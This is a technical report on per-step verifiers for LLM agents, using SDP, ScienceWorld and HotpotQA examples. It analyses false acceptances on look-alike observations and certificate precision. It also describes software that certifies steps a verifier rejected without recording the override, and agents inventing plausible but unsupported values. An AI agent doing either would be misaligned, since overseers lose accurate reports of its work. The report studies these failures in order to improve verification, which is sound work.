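# Per-step verification in LLM agents: false positives on look-alike observations and the reliability of certified states

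## What a per-step verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions may be clicks, keystrokes, web searches or calls to other programs. After each action the agent receives an *observation*, such as the text of a page, a screenshot, a tool's output or a passage from a search. The model uses the observation to choose the next action, and this repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches a resource limit. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a *run*, which many papers call a trajectory.

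Per-step verification adds a check to each turn of this loop. Before acting, the agent writes down a *condition*, a sentence about the world that should be true once the action has worked. (Papers also call it a predicate, a postcondition or a milestone.) After the action, a *verifier*, usually also a language model, decides whether the observation satisfies the condition. If the verifier accepts, the agent records the condition as a *certified state* and treats it as true in later steps. The term comes from *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026).

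LLM agents use a per-step verifier because most of their environments don't signal success. A chess program always has the exact position, and the rules determine who has won. Jeong and colleagues point out that web browsers, terminals and text simulators instead return raw text, with no list of possible states and no signal that the task is finished.

An explicit success message does not always mean that a step achieved its purpose. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, Huawei, 2026) describes a desktop agent in which every click or keystroke returns a success or failure mark. For a click, success means only that the input arrived at the stated place in the stated window, not that the click had the intended effect or that the file on disk matches the document on the screen. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a run can look successful when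 edits remain unsaved or when an operation fails without a visible warning. Later steps then build on any error that was not caught when it occurred.

### What goes in and what comes out

The verifier needs at least the condition and the observation, the only two inputs in the formal definition by Jeong and colleagues. In practice, designers add more. For a simulator of school science experiments, the same team also gives the verifier the action, the change in the task score and a note on whether the agent has just entered a new room. *EchoPath* (2026), a memory system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives its verifier the expected outcome and screenshots from before and after the action.

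Some verifiers also receive the history of the run, which can include the agent's claim that it has met the condition. That claim matches the condition even when the page doesn't, so the verifier could wrongly accept it as evidence. The verifier prompt in *OS-Themis* (2026), a system for judging such agents, therefore lets the verifier use the history and the agent's stated intentions as context but not as proof.

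A verifier's simplest output is yes or no. Jeong and colleagues instead count how many consecutive planned conditions one observation satisfies, with zero meaning that even the next one fails. *EchoPath* uses four statuses (succeeded, progressed, pending, blocked) and reserves "succeeded" for outcomes that are directly visible or that other evidence proves. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, define a verifier more generally as a function that returns a numerical score and sometimes written feedback. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, allows a third verdict, abstention, which stops the agent and calls a person. Whatever the format, the agent must eventually decide whether to proceed as if the condition holds. A score therefore needs a threshold, and raising it reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections.

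### Order 4417 and order 4471

Suppose an agent has to confirm order 4417 in a supplier's web shop. It writes the condition "order 4417 is confirmed", clicks a button, and gets a page that reads "Order 4471 confirmed". The agent clicked the button in the neighbouring row, and order 4417 is still open.

A careful reader compares the numbers digit by digit, sees that they differ, and can stop there. If the numbers had matched, the reader would also need to check whether "confirmed" describes a finished event or is just the label of a tab that lists confirmed orders. The reader would then check whether the page dates from after the click, and whether the shop has stored the change or a dialog still requires a final "OK".

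A reader who judges by resemblance finds the word "order", a number made of the same four digits, and the word "confirmed", all where confirmations normally appear. This is a *superficial match*, an observation that shares words, layout or topic with the condition without making it true.

The example is invented, but designers of real checks guard against similar errors. Abrich's software filters out cases where "$500" appears inside "$5000". In one task from *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents on individual interface elements, the agent must filter a table of invoices displayed beside similar tables of orders and payouts, then press the invoice table's "Apply" button. The programmed check explicitly lists near-miss states so that none of them counts as success. People also mistake look-alikes for the correct result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reproduces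 a false positive from the human labels in AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs. The task asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the run ended on a phone screenshot.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. This is the order-number error in another setting. A check that tested only whether the value appeared somewhere accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. A language model given the same evidence as the team's strict rule-based checker accepted about three times as many of them as that checker did. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, since they certified only about a quarter of all claims and left many sound ones uncertified.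 These figures are for single claims in finished papers, not for steps or runs.

*SIN-Bench* (2026) tests this more directly. In its verification task, models judge whether a piece of scientific evidence supports an answer. They easily reject clearly irrelevant evidence. On near misses, where the answer is right but the evidence is insufficient, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an accuracy of 0.417, GPT-5 reached 0.208, and several other models scored close to zero. These results cover single question-and-evidence pairs and models that are now at least a generation old. The near misses also came from items on which cross-validation had failed to agree, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. Still, the gap between the easy and hard cases is large enough that a model's ability to reject irrelevant evidence is a poor indicator of whether it can catch near misses.

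### The table of errors

A verdict is either accept or reject, and the condition is either true or false. That gives four cases:

| | Order 4417 is confirmed (condition true) | Order 4417 is still open (condition false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Verifier rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A false acceptance may lead the agent to book a courier for an order that the supplier has not begun to pack, and a false rejection may lead it to confirm the order again and buy the goods twice.

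Which column a case falls in depends on the actual state of the world, not on the quality of the verifier's reasoning. If a colleague had confirmed order 4417 an hour earlier, accepting the 4471 page would fall in the top left cell by luck.

Two rates describe the verifier:

*a* = P(accept | condition false), the false acceptance rate

*r* = P(reject | condition true), the false rejection rate

Someone who relies on a certified state needs a different number: the share of accepted conditions that are true. This is *certificate precision*. If *p* is the share of checked conditions that really hold, then

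precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Suppose a verifier with *a* = 10% and *r* = 5% checks 1,000 steps. On an easy task where 900 steps succeed, it accepts 855 of those and 10 of the 100 failures, so 855 of 865 certificates are true, a precision of 99%. On a hard task where only 200 steps succeed, the same verifier accepts 190 of those and 80 of the 800 failures, and precision drops to 70%.

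The same thing happens in measured data on verdicts for whole runs. Sun and colleagues had a vision-language model judge finished runs in one pass. It wrongly accepted 27.9% of the failed runs on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. Yet its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and 42.9% on ScienceBoard. These figures imply that about 44% of the OSWorld runs had succeeded, compared with about 24% on ScienceBoard. The judge also missed a larger share of the true successes on ScienceBoard, but that accounts for only five or six points of the gap in precision.

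Neither error rate can be inferred from the other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, report that on one set of mathematics problems an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. They find that model-based verifiers tend towards accepting answers, but there are exceptions, including one model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. All of these rates are for final answers, so they show how much verifiers vary but don't give a value of *a* for an agent's steps.

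The rate *a* also averages over every way a condition can be false, so its value depends on which kinds of failure are common. Suppose nine in ten failed steps produce an obvious error page and the tenth produces a look-alike. A verifier that rejects every error page and accepts every look-alike has *a* = 10%, the same as one that wrongly accepts a random tenth of all failures. In a shop full of similar order numbers, where look-alikes are a larger share of failures, the first verifier's *a* would be much higher.

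### Opposite uses of "false positive"

Authors differ on which outcome they call "positive", so "false positive" means opposite errors in different papers. Some call success the positive outcome, which makes a false positive a false acceptance. Jeong and colleagues use the term this way when they warn of false positives on superficially matching observations. Sun and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi, and Andrade and colleagues follow the same convention.

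Other work treats an alarm as the positive outcome. Abrich considers a critic that inspects every step and can veto it, so a false positive is a veto of a harmless step. Abrich's calculation of how such errors accumulate over a run therefore applies to wrongly vetoed steps, not wrongly certified ones. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, likewise counts a flag on a faultless run as a false positive.

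The meaning of "precision" is reversed too. In Mohammadi, it is the share of alarms that point to a real fault. One judge in that study raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, so the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs contained faults, the judge's precision would be 1.00 at the observed rate and 0.55 at the top of the interval. These figures measure how far to trust an alarm about a whole run, so they don't directly show how far to trust a certificate.

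*False acceptance* and *false rejection* each have the same meaning under either convention, so this report uses them instead of "false positive" from here on. *AgentProofBench* (2026) also uses the term "false acceptance" in its tests of verifiers for web agents.

### A certificate is not a proof

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) defines formal verification for agents as determining whether a plan satisfies a property written in a logical language. A positive result follows from the stated premises by logical rules, whereas a certified state depends on one model's reading of one observation, which can be hasty.

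Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the verifier's *soundness*, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. Strict soundness would require *a* = 0. A fallible verifier can at best have an upper limit on *a*, which someone has to estimate on labelled cases.

A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi observe that the kernel of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement but cannot certify that the statement captures the intended problem. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In the web shop, a program could compare 4417 with 4471 without confusing them, but a person or a model would still have to choose which database field to query. A field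 called "confirmed" might record the customer's confirmation when the task concerned the supplier's.

### One step or the whole run

A per-step verifier judges one condition at one moment. Most published error rates are instead for verdicts on the whole task, usually made after the agent has stopped, and they can't be converted into per-step error rates.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far step correctness and run outcome can diverge. Its annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. In failed runs, the share of correct steps ranged from 25.5% on a set of multi-hop questions to 64.3% on a set of function-calling tasks. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were incorrect, depending on the task set. These labels differ slightly from a verifier's judgments because they grade whether a step helped, not whether a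 condition holds. For example, a sensible request to a valid address that returns an error is labelled neutral, although the condition "the page is open" is false.

A judge can inspect every step and still produce only run-level figures. Mohammadi planted faults in a simulated support desk, such as a refund of the correct amount without the required eligibility check. A model given only the request and the final reply could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones when the fault left the reply unchanged. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faulty runs. But the detection rate records only whether each run was flagged.

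The denominators differ as well. Abrich's silent error rate is the share of all tasks that end in a *silent error*, meaning that the system reports the run as verified although the task was not properly done. In the hard 1,000-step example above, the 80 false acceptances are 8% of all steps, 10% of the false conditions and 30% of the certificates. A paper might correctly report any of these figures as its error rate.

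*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing measurement to a per-step verdict. Its annotators marked whether each step of long desktop tasks completed a subgoal. The best model judges scored about 94 to 95 macro-F1 on these labels, against 97.6 for a second human. Macro-F1 averages performance over the "completed" and "not completed" classes, so it doesn't give *a* or *r* separately. The score also covers only steps on which the judge had already identified the subgoal correctly and agreed with the annotators about feasibility and progress, which removes some of the harder cases. The judge read the entire run in one request, including everything after the step in question, whereas a per-step verifier has to decide before the later steps happen.

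## The State-Centric Decision Process: how a condition becomes a certified state

Jeong and colleagues introduced the State-Centric Decision Process (SDP) in May 2026 as a framework that includes a per-step verifier. They designed it to give LLM agents a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. It also has the *Markov property*, which means that once you know the current state, the earlier history does not help you predict the next one. Many methods for training and evaluating agents assume an MDP.

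Jeong and colleagues argue that no fixed set of states would work for a web browser or a terminal, because the details that matter depend on the goal. The contents of a shopping basket, for example, matter to an agent that has to check out but not to one that summarises the shop's pages. A description detailed enough for every goal would amount to keeping the whole history. An SDP agent therefore writes its own states as conditions chosen for its goal.

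### The loop and the count *k*

Four operators make up the framework. In the formal definition, each reads only a few things:

| Operator | Reads | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| PROPOSE | the current certified state and the goal | the next condition |
| REALIZE | the current certified state and the next condition | an action |
| VALIDATE | the remaining conditions and the new observation | a count, *k* |
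| REPLAN | the current certified state, the goal and the record of the run | a new sequence of conditions |

Before acting, the agent applies PROPOSE repeatedly until the sequence of conditions reaches the goal. The resulting plan consists of conditions rather than actions, so "the pot contains water" can stay in the plan whether the agent fills the pot at a sink or a fountain.

The agent then enters a loop in which REALIZE chooses an action, the environment responds, and VALIDATE compares the response with the remaining conditions. If *k* is 1 or more, the next *k* conditions become certified states. If *k* is 0, REALIZE tries another action for the same condition. Once the failures use up an attempt budget, *b*, REPLAN discards the rest of the plan and writes a new one from the current certified state.

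Jeong and colleagues use a count because one action sometimes satisfies several conditions. In their example, the agent must compute an athlete's average pace and then derive the total distance from it. A single piece of code can do both, and a yes-or-no verdict on the first condition would force an unnecessary second action. Multiple certifications never occurred in their trip-planning tasks, but the rate reached 37% in ScienceWorld, the simulator of school science experiments. The count saves attempts, but it also allows one misreading to produce several false certificates.

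If the verifier makes a false rejection, the agent tries again and may recover, but after a false acceptance, the agent moves on. *World State Generator* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SDP, states that execution only moves forward and never reopens the certified part of the plan. REPLAN rewrites the part of the plan after the last certified state, so it doesn't recheck existing certificates.

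### Boiling a pot of water

ScienceWorld is a simulated house in which an agent types commands and reads short replies. The simulator tracks temperature, electricity, chemical reactions and the growth of living things (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022, *ScienceWorld*). An agent usually also has to issue a "focus" command to declare which object it intends to use for the task.

For a task such as boiling water, Jeong and colleagues report a plan of seven conditions that covers 36 actions in the benchmark's hand-written solution. A plan of that length might be:

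1. The location of a metal pot is known to the agent.
2. The agent's inventory contains a metal pot.
3. The metal pot contains water.
4. The agent has focused on the water.
5. The metal pot is on a stove that is switched on.
6. The water has been heated to a boil.
7. The task score reaches 100.

The second, sixth and seventh conditions come from the State-Centric Decision Process paper, and the first follows a pattern described there. The others are invented to complete the example. The simulator's replies below are real replies from a boiling task recorded in *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (2024), which tested a different agent.

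The agent starts in the hallway and walks to the kitchen. The pot is in a closed cupboard, so the agent can't see it. It opens the cupboard and picks up the pot, and the simulator returns "You move the metal pot to the inventory.", which confirms that condition 2 is met.

Next the agent puts the pot in the sink and turns on the tap. The simulator replies "The sink is now activated," which mentions neither the pot nor any water, so a strict verifier should return 0 for condition 3. A lenient one might accept it, because pots in running sinks usually fill. The agent then focuses on the substance in the pot, and the simulator replies "You focus on the water." This shows that the pot contains water and that the agent has focused on it. If condition 3 was still open, *k* is 2.

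The agent moves the pot to the stove and switches the stove on. It then measures the water repeatedly, getting readings of 13, 28, 58, 78 and 98 degrees. At the lower readings, examining the pot's contents returns "A substance called water." The task ends only when the agent examines steam.

Condition 6 is false during most of these measurements, but the verifier receives a task score that rises before the condition is met. Wang and colleagues designed the score to increase at optional subgoals, including turning on the stove and warming the substance by 10 degrees. A higher score is evidence of progress, but it can appear long before the water boils. A verifier that treats the increase as confirmation would certify condition 6 too early.

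In ScienceWorld, that mistake would not make the run look successful, because Jeong and colleagues prevent the language model from certifying the final condition. A program accepts it only when the simulator reports completion. The agent would be left with the final condition, "the task score reaches 100", and none about heating. The agent could spend its full budget of 30 attempts on it before REPLAN wrote new conditions. The water might boil in the meantime if the stove was still on, which would make the certificate true. But if the agent had already taken the pot off, nothing in its certified record would show that it should put the pot back.

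### What the certificates supply

At the end of a run, the agent has a list of certified states and the actions that led to them. Jeong and colleagues match this list to the parts of an MDP. The conditions in the plan are the *states*, and VALIDATE links each observation to them. A certified state, an action and the next certified state form a *transition*. The run *terminates* when the agent certifies the goal. They also treat *k* as a *credit* signal, because it records how many conditions each action achieved.

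The paper does not apply any training or evaluation method that uses these objects, but claims that such methods now have well-defined inputs. Those inputs all depend on VALIDATE being sound. If the verifier certifies that water is boiling at 78 degrees, the record contains a transition that never happened and wrongly credits an action with causing it.

*World State Generator*, published in September, shows how such records can become training data. The team ran three open models through the SDP loop in 226,316 episodes in artificial worlds. They collected the plans that the models rewrote after a rejection, and kept a plan only if the run later certified at least one of its conditions. About half of the 238,563 plans they kept came from episodes that never reached the goal. A program checked the final goal in every episode, but in six of the seven kinds of world a language model judged the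 intermediate conditions, using the program's log as evidence. In those six kinds, a false acceptance could therefore put a useless repair into the training set.

The original framework performed well on all five task sets that Jeong and colleagues tried:

| Task set | Measure | SDP | Best other method in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | plans that meet every constraint | 65.6% | 44.4% |
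| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | average score | 59.2 | 47.9 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | accuracy | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | exact match | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| MuSiQue (two- to four-step questions) | exact match | 41.4% | 34.2% |

All of these figures are scores on finished tasks, so none measures the verifier's error rate. The comparison excludes methods that need training. SDP used GPT-4 in ScienceWorld and GPT-4o for the other results in the table, while some of the competing methods used different models. SDP's advantage in ScienceWorld was larger on long tasks, where it scored 50.4 and the next-best method scored 34.8. In *World State Generator*, the same loop with two open models of around 30 billion parameters averaged only about 36 on ScienceWorld. The scores rose to 44.4 and 46.8 once a trained model rewrote the failed plans.

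Jeong and colleagues name inaccurate validation as the main cause of failure in ScienceWorld, ahead of poor planning and poor choice of actions. They don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, and they compared verdicts with correct answers only on the two question-answering sets. They noticed that very abstract conditions confused the verifier and that conditions about a single observable change worked best.

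A manual review of failed runs in the follow-up points to a different main cause. The runs came from ScienceWorld and DeepPlanning, a set of shopping tasks. In 45% of them, the agent did not reach a correctly written condition. In another 20%, the verifier rejected a condition that already held. These percentages are shares of failed runs, not the false rejection rate *r*, and they combine two task sets and use different models from the original experiments. They confirm that the verifier makes harmful mistakes, but they cover only false rejections. Neither paper reports a false acceptance rate for ScienceWorld.

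### Program checks and model judgement

SDP doesn't prescribe how VALIDATE should work, so a certificate can mean different things in different environments.

In TravelPlanner, a Python program does all the validation. The agent must choose transport, hotels, meals and attractions within a budget. Before each choice, the program removes every option that is missing from the reference data, breaks a rule of the trip, repeats an earlier restaurant or attraction, or costs more than the remaining money. The language model then picks from at most 30 of the remaining options. A later check adds up the costs and confirms that the plan includes the required cuisines.

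This makes a superficial match almost impossible, because the program compares typed fields instead of interpreting sentences. But it leaves VALIDATE with very little to reject. Jeong and colleagues estimate that removing VALIDATE was the most damaging change on all of the five task sets except TravelPlanner. About a third of the TravelPlanner plans still failed the benchmark's full test. Most of the failures they describe are runs that got stuck choosing a hotel or return transport after certifying 44% of their conditions. The program could ensure that each accepted choice was affordable, but not that an affordable hotel was available.

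A language model gives most verdicts in ScienceWorld, but a program handles three cases first. The program certifies everything left in the plan when the simulator reports that the task is complete. It returns 0 when the simulator rejects a command, or when only the goal remains and the task is unfinished. An earlier version sorted conditions into eight fixed types such as "navigate" and "acquire", but the team found it brittle because each new environment would have needed its own types and rules.

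The first of these shortcuts can create false certificates. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can boil water over a campfire instead of a stove. If it did so while condition 5 was still open, the program would certify "the metal pot is on a stove that is switched on" along with everything else. That certificate would be false, though it wouldn't harm the task. A worse error is possible because the shortcut responds to a "done" flag as well as to a full score. A ScienceWorld episode can also end in failure, and if the simulator raises the flag then too, the program would certify all the remaining conditions of a failed run.

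AssistantBench contains questions that require web research, such as which gyms lie within half a mile of a New York park. The agent splits the question into up to five steps, each with three phases. First, the software runs the searches and downloads pages. Then a language model writes a finding from the new evidence and the findings already certified. Finally, in a separate call, a model judges whether the finding adequately addresses the purpose of the step.

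The last question is weaker than asking whether the finding is true. A list of six gyms addresses the step "find gyms near the park" even if two of them are a mile away. The second phase also reads earlier certified findings, so an error in one finding can become part of the evidence for the next. Each experiment used the same language model for planning, acting and judging, so a misunderstanding that produced a bad finding might also affect the verdict on it.

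*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of which criteria an agent's verifier can check by program, describes the danger of using program checks too widely. Sending a simple comparison to a language model wastes money, but counting the calls reveals the waste. Sending a question that needs judgement to a program is worse, because the program can certify something it never assessed, and the verdict looks like any other. In TravelPlanner, a program can prove that a hotel costs less than the remaining budget. If the condition were "the hotel is suitable for a quiet holiday", a program could find the word "quiet" in the listing and return yes without testing whether the hotel is suitable.

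*World State Generator* partly combines the two approaches. In one of its worlds, an agent tries to submit an invoice for payment while the invoice is still a draft, and the program rejects the request. A language model then judges whether the condition "the invoice has been submitted for payment" holds, but it reads the program's log and the database table instead of the page a person would see. The program has already established what the action changed, so the model has less to infer. The team suggests writing programmed checks for more intermediate conditions and using the results to train the verifier.

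### Conditions accepted without evidence

In all the cases so far, the verifier checks whether a condition holds. Jeong and colleagues also include rules that accept some conditions when the evidence is missing or the verifier has already rejected them. They describe three in their appendix and give a practical reason for each.

One rule concerns exploration in ScienceWorld. A condition such as "the location of a metal pot is known to the agent" counts as satisfied when the agent enters a room for the first time, even if it hasn't seen the pot. In the boiling task, the agent would earn this certificate on entering the kitchen, even with the pot still in a closed cupboard. It could also earn it by entering the greenhouse. The rule exists because objects in closed containers are invisible. Without it, the team found that agents could not satisfy an exploration condition if the object was hidden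 in a container in an unvisited room, and the plan got stuck.

On AssistantBench, the software passes a step after two consecutive rejections if the finding has any substantive content, because partial information scores higher than endless retries. About 40% of the certified steps on AssistantBench involved at least one rejection, so this rule had many opportunities to apply, but the team doesn't report how often it did.

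The other AssistantBench rule applies to the final answer. If the answer is empty or a refusal, the agent tries again with more randomness and an instruction to return the closest matches. After three weak attempts, the software accepts the best answer available, because submitting something is better than nothing.

These are sensible rules for getting a good score, but strictness also has a drawback. Jeong and colleagues found that pressure for complete results led the agent to fill gaps with plausible but unsupported values. Passing on partial findings, marked as uncertain, worked better.

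The software's rules can certify a step that the verifier rejected. A better verifier would not remove these false acceptances, because they don't come from misreading an observation. When a step passes after two rejections, the verifier may well have been right both times. As Jeong and colleagues describe the AssistantBench record, each certified finding has a goal, some evidence and a validated conclusion, but no field that shows whether the verifier accepted the finding or the software overruled the verifier. Someone who later audits the record, or trains a model on it, would count both as the same kind of success.

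None of the three reasons requires this. The agent could move on after two rejections and mark the condition as unresolved. It could also record "the agent has entered a new room", which is true, instead of "the location of the pot is known". The plan would still advance, and the agent could see in later steps what remained uncertain.

### The Markov proposition

Jeong and colleagues support the framework with a proposition that SDP runs have the Markov property. Write *s* for the current certified state and *L* for the list of conditions still to come. Then, for any earlier history,

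P(next certified state | *s*, *L*, history) = P(next certified state | *s*, *L*)

If two runs have the same certified state and the same remaining plan, knowing how each got there should not help predict what the agent will certify next.

The proof checks each way the history could matter. REALIZE chooses an action from *s* and the next condition, and VALIDATE computes *k* from *L* and the new observation, so neither reads the history. The history could otherwise matter only through the observation, and the proposition assumes that, given the action, the environment's response depends on the past only through *s* and *L*. REPLAN does read the record, but its only effect is to produce a new *L*.

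The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption. Jeong and colleagues call the assumption mild because their states are conditions that the agent has certified, not full descriptions of the environment. But how the environment responds depends on its actual state, such as what is in the pot, even if the agent has certified something different.

In two runs, the agent has just certified "the metal pot contains water". In the first, it put the pot in the sink and turned on the tap. In the second, it turned on the tap with the pot still in its inventory and read "The sink is now activated", and the verifier wrongly accepted the condition. Both runs have the same *s* and *L*, but if the agent now tries to focus on the water in the pot, only the first run gets a confirmation. This difference could be predicted from the history, so the assumption is false.

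A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let *q* be the probability that the current certificate is true, *u* the chance that the next action leads to a new certificate if it is, and *v* the chance if it isn't. Someone who sees only *s* and *L* should predict

P(new certificate | *s*, *L*) = *qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*

With *q* = 0.9, *u* = 0.95 and *v* = 0.10, this gives 0.865. A reader who can tell from the history whether the pot was ever in the sink would predict 0.95 for the first run and 0.10 for the second. The history stops mattering only if it contains no clue about whether the certificate is true, or if *u* and *v* are equal. They can be equal when the next step doesn't depend on the false condition. For example, certifying "the location of the pot is known" too early does little harm once the agent is holding the pot.

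Even with a perfect verifier, the assumption would not fully hold. "The metal pot is on a stove that is switched on" can be true with the water at 13 degrees or at 78. If the verifier takes longer to accept the condition in one run than in another, the water has more time to warm up, and the next measurements will differ. The certificate is true in both runs but omits the water temperature, which affects what happens next.

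The implementation also departs from the proof. In ScienceWorld, REALIZE receives recent actions, failed attempts and the rooms already visited. The verifier receives whether a room is new, so the same command with the same reply can satisfy an exploration condition in one run and fail it in another. In AssistantBench, a counter of past rejections can change the verdict from no to yes. Adding all of this to the state could restore the Markov property, but the state would then be more than a certified condition and would grow towards the complete history that SDP was meant to replace.

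Researchers encountered the same problem earlier in work on *reward machines*. A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages, and an agent moves from one stage to the next when certain events occur. A *labelling function* reports which events have occurred. In the standard definition, given in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), this function reads the true state of the world before and after each action. VALIDATE serves a similar purpose but has access only to an observation.

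*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) considers what happens when the labels can be wrong. In its example, an agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from a less valuable mineral. If it wrongly believes that it has gold, it heads for the depot and fails. The agent's belief about its current stage can quickly diverge from the actual stage. A more robust agent would dig in several places before leaving, so that it is more likely to carry some gold. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) presents a method that learns the stages themselves from noisy labels, giving most weight to histories with little uncertainty. It performed about as well as methods with hand-made reward machines.

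Two approaches keep the uncertainty that a certificate discards. Singh et al. (2026) recommend that LLM agents use a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment given everything the agent has seen and done. *AI Harness* (2026) is stricter about certification over many steps, requiring the agent to keep every state that is still possible and to make sure its next action is safe in all of them. A summary written by a language model is adequate only if it preserves every distinction that could affect what happens later. A list of certified states is a summary of this kind, and "the metal pot contains water" erases the distinction between a full pot and an empty one.

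Jeong and colleagues reply that updating a belief state requires a set of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, which a browser or terminal doesn't provide. This is a fair objection to tracking beliefs about the whole environment, but a weaker one to attaching a probability to each certificate, since the agent has already written the condition and only needs to record how likely it is to be true. The boiling agent could then treat "the metal pot contains water" as 70% likely after the tap reply, and look inside the pot before carrying it to the stove.

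## Passages that only seem to answer the question: HotpotQA and MuSiQue

In ScienceWorld, a verifier can wrongly certify that a pot contains water because it misreads the simulator's reply or because the reply never mentions the water. These causes are easier to tell apart in question answering over a set of passages, because the text doesn't change while the agent works and the passages that contain the answer are labeled.

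A *multi-hop* question requires facts from more than one document. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke, then look up his date of birth. Yorke is the *bridge entity*, which connects the first hop to the second. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's roughly 113,000 questions from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead joins existing single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops. To answer "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", a reader needs to find Belfast, then Northern Ireland, then the pound sterling.

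Both datasets mix the paragraphs needed to answer a question with *distractors*. One HotpotQA setting has two necessary paragraphs and eight distractors, which a search program selected because their wording resembled the question. MuSiQue gives 20 paragraphs per question, and its distractors come from paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions in the collection.

A distractor therefore matches the question only superficially, by construction. The text contains everything a verifier needs to reject the passage, so if it accepts one, the error can't be due to an outdated page or an unsaved change.

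The answer keys are less reliable than the passages. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), Chu, Damm and colleagues had people check whether the supplied passages supported a unique answer that matched the key. Only 333 of 400 HotpotQA questions and 255 of 600 MuSiQue questions passed, so some apparent mistakes on MuSiQue are probably due to faulty questions.

### The right title and the wrong film

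Suppose an agent is asked, "In which city was the director of the 1962 film *The Glass Harbour* born?" (The film and the people are invented.) In the correct chain, the director is Marta Lindqvist, who was born in Turku.

For the first hop, the agent searches for the director and gets a passage that begins "*The Glass Harbour* is a 1994 drama directed by Daniel Marsh". It writes the finding "Daniel Marsh directed *The Glass Harbour*" and cites the passage. The verifier accepts the finding because the passage contains the right title, the words "directed by" and a name where the answer should be. Only the year in the passage is wrong, and the finding doesn't include it.

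The agent now searches for Marsh's birthplace, reads a biography and writes "Daniel Marsh was born in Leeds". The verifier accepts this too, this time correctly. The run ends with the wrong city, although only the first certificate is false. Checking the second hop more carefully wouldn't have helped, because Marsh was born in Leeds.

The first verdict combined two judgements: whether the passage supports the finding, which it does, and whether the finding answers the sub-question "Who directed the 1962 film?", which it doesn't.

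### The hop check

On both datasets, SDP verifies each hop with a mixture of program rules and model judgement. Jeong and colleagues describe four parts:

1. A program rejects findings that contain phrases such as "does not provide", "not mentioned" or "not specified".
2. The program looks for the paragraph whose title the agent cited. It tries an exact match, then a partial match, then the results of earlier searches.
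3. A language model reads that paragraph and judges whether it supports the finding and whether the finding correctly answers the sub-question.
4. If the program can't find the title, or the model rejects the finding, a fallback looks for another paragraph that might support it.

The phrase filter removes only findings in which the agent states that it found nothing, so it leaves in place a confident wrong answer like "Daniel Marsh directed *The Glass Harbour*".

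Partial title matching can confuse pages that share a name. Wikipedia adds a suffix to tell them apart, such as "(1962 film)" or "(1994 film)", so a citation of "The Glass Harbour" partially matches both. SDP's search component also matches the beginnings of titles so that these suffixes don't prevent it from finding a page. But the suffix may be the only part of the title that identifies the right film, so the model in the third part has to distinguish the films.

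Citation researchers often split this judgement into parts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scores a source separately for relevance and factual support. In its example, a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums. The 1994 passage would pass both tests if the verifier saw only the agent's finding, so the verifier also has to check that the passage is about the film in the question.

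*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, suggests first locating the relevant content and then judging whether it supports the specific proposition. Prompts that tied the judgement to the cited page helped models detect bad citations, but also led to more false rejections, where models flagged valid citations.

### The word-overlap fallback

Jeong and colleagues added the fallback because the agent often extracted the right fact but cited the wrong paragraph. For example, it might write "Marta Lindqvist directed *The Glass Harbour*" and cite a paragraph titled "Finnish cinema" that never mentions her. Without the fallback, the verifier would reject this finding even though it is true.

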